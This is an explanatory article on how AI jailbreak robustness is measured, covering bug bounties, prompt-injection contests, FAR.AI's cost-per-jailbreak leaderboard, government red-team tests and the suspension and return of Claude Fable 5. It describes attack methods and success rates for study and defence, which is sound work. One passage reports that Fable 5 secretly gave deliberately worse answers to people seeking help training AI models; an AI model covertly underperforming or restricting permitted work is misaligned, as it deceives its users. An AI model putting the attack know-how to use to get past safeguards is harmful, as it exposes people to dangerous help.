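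In November 2026, OpenAI announced larger rewards for its general bug bounty, with a new maximum of $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That maximum consists of up to $100,000 for an exceptional find and the rest in bonuses, while ordinary critical flaws in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex earn at most $30,000 (Schock, 2026, *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*). These payments are for security flaws in OpenAI's products, so they are not a price for jailbreaks.

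### Contests that count every attempt

In Gray Swan's agent red-teaming challenge of March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their instructions in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, including at least one against every model in every type of scenario. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a higher average success rate, 12.7%, because it divides by user sessions rather than attempts. Instructions hidden in material the model read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

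Gray Swan then ran a contest on hidden instructions alone, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for $40,000 in prizes, and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios an attack had to make the model do something harmful and also leave no sign of it in the final reply. No model was immune. Afterwards the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model to see which transferred. These are results for some of the models, all of which have newer versions:

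| Model | Success per attempt in the contest | Success of the collected attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, with at least one success in 13 of 37 scenarios, while attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at least once in all 37. These rates exclude attempts in which the model carried out the harmful action but revealed it. With those included, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the attacker's action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate.

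Attacks transferred mainly from strong models to weak ones. The 44 attacks in the collection that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Success per attempt is therefore a poor estimate of what an expert achieves. No model in the contest had a rate above 8.5%, yet someone who had the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 would have succeeded nearly half the time or more on any of the other models. Mixing skill levels can easily produce such a gap. If 95 novices succeed on 1% of attempts and five experts on 40%, and all try equally often, the overall success rate is about 3%.

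Skill varied widely in a smaller contest that HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% of the 217 active players solved the introductory task and about 34% solved the final one.

The rates Dziemian and colleagues report are averages over everyone's attempts, so they can't be an upper bound on the success of the best contestants. The researchers call them an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, because contestants saw the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Those conditions favour the attacker, as does Gray Swan's request that vendors turn off their filters. The researchers also warn against reading the rates as a measure of security in real use, since people spread their effort unevenly.

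Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan has since organised a three-week public bounty on agents as companies deploy them. The bounty should show more about finished products than a contest with the filters off.

### What attackers learn in a session, and what stopping them costs

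Gandalf is an online game by the security company Lakera in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Players see each reply and can change their approach, so a session is a small adaptive attack. For *Gandalf the Red* (2025), Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues ran a version that randomly assigned players to different models, tasks and orders of defences. They collected about 280,000 prompts from 15,448 players and recorded whether each player eventually got the password.

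The last level combined a strict system prompt, a check for certain words and a second model that looked for malicious behaviour. Only players who had beaten each of these separately could reach it. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of them beat the combination, depending on the task. The models were OpenAI models from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

Players often set off alarms before they found an attack that worked. Pfister and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the game had ended a session after the third alarm. On the combined defence, this would have stopped 75% of the attacks that no individual check had caught. But these players had no reason to avoid alarms, and a determined attacker could probably open a new account.

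The same rule would lock out some legitimate users. Pfister and colleagues wrote 60 harmless requests that resembled attacks, and most of the defences blocked these much more often than everyday requests. Defensive instructions in the system prompt also made the model's answers to ordinary questions shorter and changed their content. These changes occurred even when the model didn't refuse, so they wouldn't show up in a false refusal rate.

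### How to read a bounty with no winner

In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of instructions against prompt injection. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and all of them failed. He takes this as a sign that developers' training against such attacks is working, but advises against relying on it where an attack could do irreversible damage.

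If the 6,000 emails were a random sample, the 3/n rule would put the success rate below 0.05%. But that bound covers only emails like the ones participants sent, and they sent an average of three each. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) argues that a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the assistant is more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. Gray Swan's stronger attack program had succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of graphical-interface scenarios.

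One success is enough to disprove a claim that nobody can break a system. A lack of success counts only to the extent that the attackers would have found a weakness if there was one. Let p be the probability, before the bounty, that the system has a weakness of the relevant kind, and q the probability that the participants would find it. If nobody wins, the probability that the weakness exists becomes

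p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose the probability p that a system has an exploitable flaw is 80%, and a bounty then finds nothing. If the bounty was thorough, with a 90% chance q of finding such a flaw, p falls to 29%, but if it was casual, with q at 10%, p falls only to 78%. The number of attempts is a poor guide to q, because 2,000 people sending three emails each may never try what one expert would find in a week. Hours per person, the participants' experience and the size of the reward are better guides.

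### The reward as a price

A reward is also a rough market price for a break. It's worth a skilled attacker's while to try if

chance of winning × reward > hours needed × value of an hour

Someone who values an hour at $150 and expects to need 100 hours would spend $15,000 worth of time. If they see a 50% chance of success, a $25,000 reward is worth only $12,500 to them on average, so they stay away. A $50,000 reward is worth $25,000, enough to justify the effort. An unclaimed $25,000 reward would then show that the amount was too low to attract them, but not whether they could have succeeded.

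A claimed reward gives an upper limit on the price of an attack. In February 2025, $20,000 was enough to buy a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's demonstration system. Prizes in the injection contest came to less than $5 per successful attack, though Gray Swan did not pay for each one separately. The difference gives some idea of how much harder it is to find a universal jailbreak than to make one attack work once.

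These prices are rough because people don't attack only for money. Anthropic's payments came to about $20 per estimated hour in the private bounty and $15 in the public challenge, probably less than an experienced consultant would accept. Many participants presumably also wanted practice or recognition. A criminal might spend far more than the reward if the answers were worth more to them, and would have no reason to report the weakness.

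### Rules, bans and secrecy

The rules determine what counts as a break. Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic's private bounty asked for a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's reason was that a non-expert building a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. That is plausible, but someone with expertise might need help with only one, and more than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question.

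Payment rules also shape the attacks people look for. Anthropic paid for answers half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so participants had little reason to seek more detail. The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran rewarded the shortest successful input.

Contests usually let people fail thousands of times without losing their accounts, which makes the system look weaker than it would be in service. They are more realistic when an attack must not set off any alarm. For GPT-5, OpenAI required the winning prompt to get every question answered without triggering moderation. However, an attacker who can replace banned accounts cheaply can keep failing and trying again, much as a contestant can.

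Secrecy can distort the public record even if every published result is true. Suppose ten developers run private bounties, participants break five of the systems, and only the other five developers publish. Readers will see five bounties and no winners. Private bounties can also miss skilled attackers, because developers exclude applicants they don't trust and some experts won't sign a non-disclosure agreement. Before a bounty opens, a developer could commit to publishing the number of active participants, the hours they worked and the number of winners, none of which would help anyone repeat an attack.

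## Independent tests that report cost and time

Some outside testers measure how much money or time it takes to break a safeguard to a set standard. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The UK government's AI Security Institute records how many hours its experts need. System cards usually report an attacker's success rate within a fixed budget instead.

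### How FAR.AI builds and scores its attacks

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, started from 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves. The rest modify an attack by adding context (21), changing the form of the content (17), or sending a fixed follow-up message (6). A complete attack combines one of the 23 with any valid selection of the others, which gives more than 100 million possible attacks.

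FAR.AI could run only a tiny sample of these combinations. It drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work. The attacks had 360 goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the goals were technical requests for information that is harmful in itself, and outside experts reviewed these requests. The other half openly stated a harmful purpose.

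Each attack started with 8 goals in each domain. If it succeeded on at least half of a domain's goals, it moved on to 24 others in that domain, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, to all 72. Three automated judges scored each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and a reply counted as a success only if it satisfied all three.

Timm and colleagues count an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 goals in any one domain. Anthropic's bounties were stricter, since a winner had to get every question answered, but they used only eight or ten questions.

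### From jailbreaks to dollars

FAR.AI's headline figure is a simple average:

cost per universal jailbreak = money spent attacking the model ÷ universal jailbreaks found

| Model | Found in 1,000 random attacks | Found in 500 expert attacks | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 (estimate) |
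| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 (estimate) |

The first two costs imply that FAR.AI spent roughly $3,700 on random attacks against Grok 4.5 and $5,000 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. These amounts include what the models' developers charged for queries, but not salaries or the work of building the toolkit.

The average treats ten near-copies of one jailbreak as ten discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend who tests one candidate at a time and stops at the first success:

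cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (candidates per success) × R

Here c is the price of one query and s is the share of candidates that pass a quick screen of 8 queries. A candidate that passes gets 95 more queries to confirm it is reliable. R is at least 1 and rises when the successful attacks are mostly variations of one idea. Suppose a query costs 5 cents, a tenth of candidates pass the screen, 1 in 100 is universal, and R is 1.5. Each candidate then takes 17.5 queries on average, or about 88 cents, and the search costs about $131.

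The estimated cost of breaking a model depends heavily on the method used. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. The one-at-a-time method gives $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the screen. Grok 4.5 is cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro under either version of that method, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the prices.

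When no attack succeeds, the formula has no finite answer, so Timm and colleagues substitute a floor based on the 3/n rule. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate is probably at most about 3 in 1,000, so a search should take at least 333 candidates on average. The floor depends heavily on the size of the test, and ten times as many failures would make it ten times as high. Random search found no successful attacks on Fable 5 in any domain or on Grok 4.5 in biology, so both have the same floor of $14,200.

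The $14,200 figure is also a lower bound on the average cost, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker who spent a tenth of that would still have about a 10% chance of success.

The announcement also overstates the result for Grok 4.5 by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information in every domain. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology with either search, and most of the universal jailbreaks they found with random search worked in only one domain.

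### Why a failure means more than a pass

None of FAR.AI's attacks adapts to its target. The follow-up messages are the same whatever the model replies, and the red-teamer didn't tune the 500 expert attacks to any particular model. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to each reply because running them on so many goals would have cost too much. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

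A model that fails such a test is clearly weak, since an attacker needs no skill at reading its replies. Errors by the judges can't explain the failures, because the judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies in a check against 600 human labels, and an attack needs 54 successes out of 72 to count. However, FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were correct, so some of the instructions may not have worked.

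Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Fable 5 withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, but in Franco's study an adaptive search succeeded against the model on 5.0% of the goals.

The judges also missed 23.6% of the real successes overall, and 33% in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology goal would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. They can't be spread quite that evenly, because FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding none for Grok 4.5 is less reassuring than it looks. The problem matters less for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because the labellers read 100 replies each from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful attacks.

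FAR.AI uses the same reasoning in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it published with the leaderboard. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably gets dangerous help from it. FAR.AI says meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, but failing it shows the developer has left out defences that its competitors already use. It recommends several layers of defence, including input and output filters and monitoring of the model's reasoning or internal activity.

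The leaderboard doesn't penalize false refusals. When FAR.AI sent the 360 requests without a jailbreak, Fable 5's safeguards blocked all of them before the model produced any text. FAR.AI sent no harmless requests for comparison.

FAR.AI has also worked with some of the companies it ranks. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI's earlier tests led OpenAI and Google to make fixes to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer that has fixed weaknesses FAR.AI found may do better against FAR.AI's methods than against another tester's, though Gemini 3.1 Pro evidently still did poorly.

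FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted copy before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. The companies have since released successors to all four models. SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.6 reports fewer successful jailbreaks on the company's own standard set, but no cost that can be compared with the $58.

### A model that would have passed the 1-in-20 rule

FAR.AI also sent each goal to each model ten times without a jailbreak, and counted the goal as answered if any of the ten replies succeeded. Grok 4.5 answered 1 of the 144 chemical and biological goals, or 0.7%. Allowing for chance, that supports a rate below about 3% for requests like these, well within xAI's former limit of 5%. But a jailbreak technique that works on at least three quarters of the chemical goals costs $102, as estimated by the one-at-a-time method.

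SpaceXAI broke no promise here, because it launched Grok 4.5 under its June framework, which has no such limit. Under the old rule, Grok 4.5 would have passed a test that used only plain requests and failed one that included these jailbreaks.

In the domains that the old limit didn't cover, Grok 4.5 did worse even with no jailbreak. It answered 7 of 72 radiological and nuclear goals (nearly 10%), 4 of 72 explosives goals and 3 of 72 cyberattack goals.

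FAR.AI found an even wider gap in a Chinese model that November. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. With one short text, the same for every request and written without feedback from the model, it complied with up to 99.4%.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's red team studies a system and revises its attacks, so its results cover what FAR.AI left out. By December 2025, the team had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from that month describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, the red team's leader put the times at about 10 minutes and 7 hours.

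That is real progress, but a success rate would not have shown it, because the experts eventually broke both models. The progress is limited to certain categories of request in which developers have invested heavily. According to the talk, other harmful output remains much easier to elicit, so a model can look robust in its system card and still produce toxic text for strangers within a day. The time required also varies by company. The team broke some of the latest models in about 30 minutes and others in about five hours.

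In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times article, reported that the lab's team had recently got past the hacking safeguards of the newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. That model was probably GPT-5.5, for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak a month later. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in between, and the article doesn't say whether the technique was universal. But if an expert's time is worth $150 an hour, six hours cost $900, about a sixteenth of FAR.AI's $14,200 floor. That floor is for one kind of search, and an expert who can adapt may spend far less.

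### Tests by the US government

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that each chatbot produced a feasible plan for a physical attack in under 12 hours. The requests triggered safeguards, including refusals and account suspensions, but GAO got around them with common techniques. Its staff then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, which FAR.AI's test did not do.

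GAO's result is consistent with the two-tier ranking on the leaderboard. GAO's staff needed only one plan from each product, could respond to each refusal, and chose topics that may lie outside the developers' strongest protections. The 12 hours also include the time spent drawing up the plan. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, but the size of that variation can't be estimated from one test per product.

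The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK institute evaluated Kimi K3, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with offensive cyber operations without any resistance, so an attacker would have needed effectively no money or time to jailbreak it for those requests.

### What the price depends on

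The tester's skill affects the result at least as much as the model does. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of FAR.AI's random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. An attacker with that expert's experience would probably need to try only one or two candidates against Grok 4.5. Most of the attacker's effort would be the earlier years of practice, which the cost of queries doesn't include.

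Automation replaces some of the experts' work with computation. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a program exists, a jailbreak can take far fewer expert hours even if the safeguards haven't changed. Experts also need fewer hours as their skill grows. This makes the 40-fold figure somewhat more impressive, since the institute's experts had presumably improved in the six months between the two models.

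Prices for different kinds of success also can't be compared directly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For help with chemical weapons, that chance is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. If attempts cost 10 cents each and were independent, the first success would cost about $1.75 on average against Neon and $7 against Astra. That would buy one answer, probably to an easy request, while FAR.AI's prices are for a technique that works on most requests in a domain.

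The cost of finding a jailbreak doesn't measure how much harm it makes possible. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, the scope of the technique and how easy it is to deploy. Under this proposal, two jailbreaks that each cost $200 to find could get very different grades.

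### One break, a thousand uses

An attacker pays to find a jailbreak once and can then use it many times:

cost per use = (cost of finding it ÷ number of uses) + cost of running it

Suppose a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and 10 cents to run. A single use costs $14,000.10, but over a thousand uses the average falls to $14.10. If the finder posts it online and 999 other people use it, each of them pays 10 cents, including many who would never have spent $14,000. The high cost of finding the jailbreak keeps those people out only until someone who can afford it shares the result.

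The developer can raise the attacker's cost per use again by blocking each jailbreak sooner. If it blocks each one after ten uses, a thousand uses take 100 jailbreaks, which at $14,000 each cost $1.4 million, or about $1,400 per use. That is a hundred times the cost per use when one jailbreak lasts for all thousand uses, even though the model is no harder to break the first time. This estimate is optimistic for the developer, because an attacker can often start from the last jailbreak instead of from nothing.

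A jailbreak made for one model sometimes works on a later one. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unmodified on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an attacker could use it on the newer model without spending anything to find it.

### What attackers can afford

The best reason to measure cost is that it can be compared with attackers' budgets. A person with $500 could pay for FAR.AI's kind of search against Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but probably not against Fable 5. A criminal group with $50,000 could afford to try it on all four, and a government could easily afford the same. An answer rate of 0.7% can't be compared with a budget, because it doesn't measure what a determined person must do to raise it.

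The cost of breaking a model can also be compared with the cost of getting the same information elsewhere. GAO noted that the information in its plans wasn't new, but that the products assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. If the same research would take someone four weeks, or 160 hours, and they value their time at $30 an hour, it would cost them $4,800. Breaking a model for $58 would be much cheaper than that, but if it took $14,000, they would do better to use a library. So a safeguard that can be broken can still be useful, provided that nobody shares the break and that the model offers nothing the library doesn't.

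An attacker can also switch models. FAR.AI argues that security depends on the weakest models within reach, because someone whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5. But models differ in capability, so raising the price of the strongest from $14,000 to $140,000 can still matter even when an attacker could pay $58 elsewhere. The joint evaluation found Kimi K3 well behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks, though NIST, the US agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated its overall ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. An attacker who needs abilities that weaker or less guarded models lack has to pay the leading model's price, so strong safeguards on that model mainly protect those abilities.

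## A deployed case: the withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak. On 12 June, the US government restricted the model because of a much narrower jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

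### Safeguards and evidence at launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its program for securing important software. Fable 5, the public version, has safety classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

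Some of the launch evidence came from static tests. An outside partner sent harmful requests about cyberattacks, both with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. On Anthropic's own hacking tests, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress, but nobody was trying to evade them.

The adaptive tests were less reassuring. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, the institute had extended it to multi-step malicious actions, though not to a complete long attack. The institute had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test, so it cautioned that these times don't measure Fable 5's robustness relative to other models.

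Anthropic disclosed at launch that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. The company wrote that preventing all such jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. The launch evidence therefore did not rule out a narrow jailbreak. In independent tests, FAR.AI's fixed attacks all failed, but the adaptive search in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* sometimes succeeded.

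### Four days on the market

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon notified Anthropic. They report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding during a call about something else on 11 June to White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

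The two sides describe the next day differently. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and did not explain the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for all users.

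### What the jailbreak showed

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying this standard for recalls to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

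Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds to the first statement that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic reports that several weaker models it tested, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

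Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ordinarily ask. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* says she called this "defense oriented prompting" and denied that it was a jailbreak.

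The government has disclosed little of its case. According to Anthropic, the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports Sacks's claim that the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls. An official told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Another source complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic.

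Officials may have had another reason for the decision. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* relays a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor did not name its sources, and the basis for the suspicion was unclear. If the suspicion was correct, officials had a stronger reason to act quickly, but what the group had obtained would still matter.

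Anthropic compared the results in Amazon's report with what other models could produce, while officials seem to have worried about what a Mythos-class model might produce once someone got past its safeguards. If weaker models can find the same flaws, those results gave attackers little. But the technique might also have worked on harder code, with flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its post doesn't describe any attempt to use it on harder targets.

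Outsiders can't settle the question, because they know Amazon's report mainly through Anthropic, Moussouris and unnamed officials. The directive is also weak evidence that the jailbreak was severe. Anthropic and the administration were already in a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, although Sacks denied any connection. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. One incident, however severe, also can't show how often Fable 5's safeguards fail.

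### The claims on social media

Separately, a researcher posted supposedly jailbroken answers from Fable 5 on social media. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic concluded some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content. This rebuttal doesn't apply to Amazon's finding, since Anthropic accepts that Amazon's technique worked and disputes only its importance.

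Other jailbreaks received less attention. 0DIN, a bug bounty program, says in *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* that it had 11 techniques that worked on Fable 5 before the controls. The number alone doesn't show whether any of them would have helped an attacker more than Amazon's did.

### What the 99% covers

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The "over 99%" is the share of cases in which the classifier blocks that technique. Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it tried, how much they differed, or whether anyone revised the technique to get past the new classifier. If all the cases were close copies of Amazon's prompts, even thousands of them would be weak evidence that the classifier would block a reworded version.

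If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may be too vague to help an attacker. Whether they help matters more than the exact percentage, but Anthropic's judgment on this also depends on which cases it tested.

We can infer very little about other techniques from the figure. Suppose ten techniques always get past the old classifier, and the new one stops one of them 99% of the time but has no effect on the rest. The average success rate falls from 100% to about 90%, but an attacker who knows any of the other nine still always succeeds. The real classifier probably does better, because Anthropic aimed it at a behaviour, and attackers may use other techniques to get the same behaviour.

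A blocked request may also still be answered, because Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, the weaker model may give the user much the same answer. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the answers were harmless, but it means the 99% measures how often Fable 5 is prevented from answering, and users may go without help less often than that.

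Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgment also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon had got past, so it doesn't show how much the new classifier added.

### The cost of a wide margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier should then reach only those requests, and Anthropic says this happened with Amazon's technique. The exploit demonstration fits that description less well, because Anthropic's list of cyber activities puts exploit development in a higher-risk category that Fable 5 should block. Still, an exploit that Haiku 4.5 can also write probably gives an attacker little.

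Fable 5 already had a much wider margin at launch than earlier Claude models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged its filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. At first, Fable 5 also secretly gave deliberately worse answers to people who wanted help training advanced language models, and no count of refusals would have included those answers. After an outcry, Anthropic began openly passing those requests to Opus 4.8 as well.

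The new classifier flags a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish the increase. At launch, the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions, but that is an average over all users, and a programmer who works on security would trigger them more often than someone planning a holiday. As with any false refusal, the harm depends on what the user gets instead, and an answer from Opus 4.8 is usually better than none. The suspension harmed users more, since nobody could use Fable 5 at all for 18 days.

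### A scale for jailbreaks

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Glasswing partners, including Amazon. The levels run from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level if the rules seem to understate the danger, but may not lower it. If the first axis, capability gain, scores zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

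Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. It imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, and again today. The table applies the published rules to both cases:

| Axis | Question | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | high, since no other tool finds the flaw | 0, since every scanner finds it |
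| Breadth | On how many different tasks does the technique work? | 0 if it finds only Log4Shell, higher if it finds other flaws | not needed |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with language models does an attack take? | higher if one simple prompt is enough | not needed |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain the technique? | 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, full score if it is public | not needed |
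| Level | | sum of the scores, which assessors may raise | CJS-0 |

Assessors could raise the 2021 level even if the technique found only Log4Shell, because Anthropic lists a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from the two ends of the scale: a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack (CJS-4) and a database attack that any tutorial explains (CJS-0).

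Measuring against existing tools makes sense, since blocking an answer achieves little if every scanner already provides it. But it also means a jailbreak is rated less severe when competitors release equally capable models with weak safeguards. If ten developers release models with the same weakness, each can rate the jailbreak of its own model zero because the other nine models are available.

Amazon's technique would also be CJS-0 by Anthropic's comparison, because other public models could do the same. A government assessor could reply that the comparison should include what the technique might get from Fable 5 on harder code, so the scale wouldn't have resolved the dispute without a further test.

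The Washington think tank CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes that government agencies run such tests. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, and test it on other companies' models. One of the paper's four axes, which Anthropic's scale lacks, is whether a jailbreak works only on single questions or also in long tasks the model carries out by itself. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal, which Ferreira reported, is closer to Anthropic's.

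### Severity or frequency

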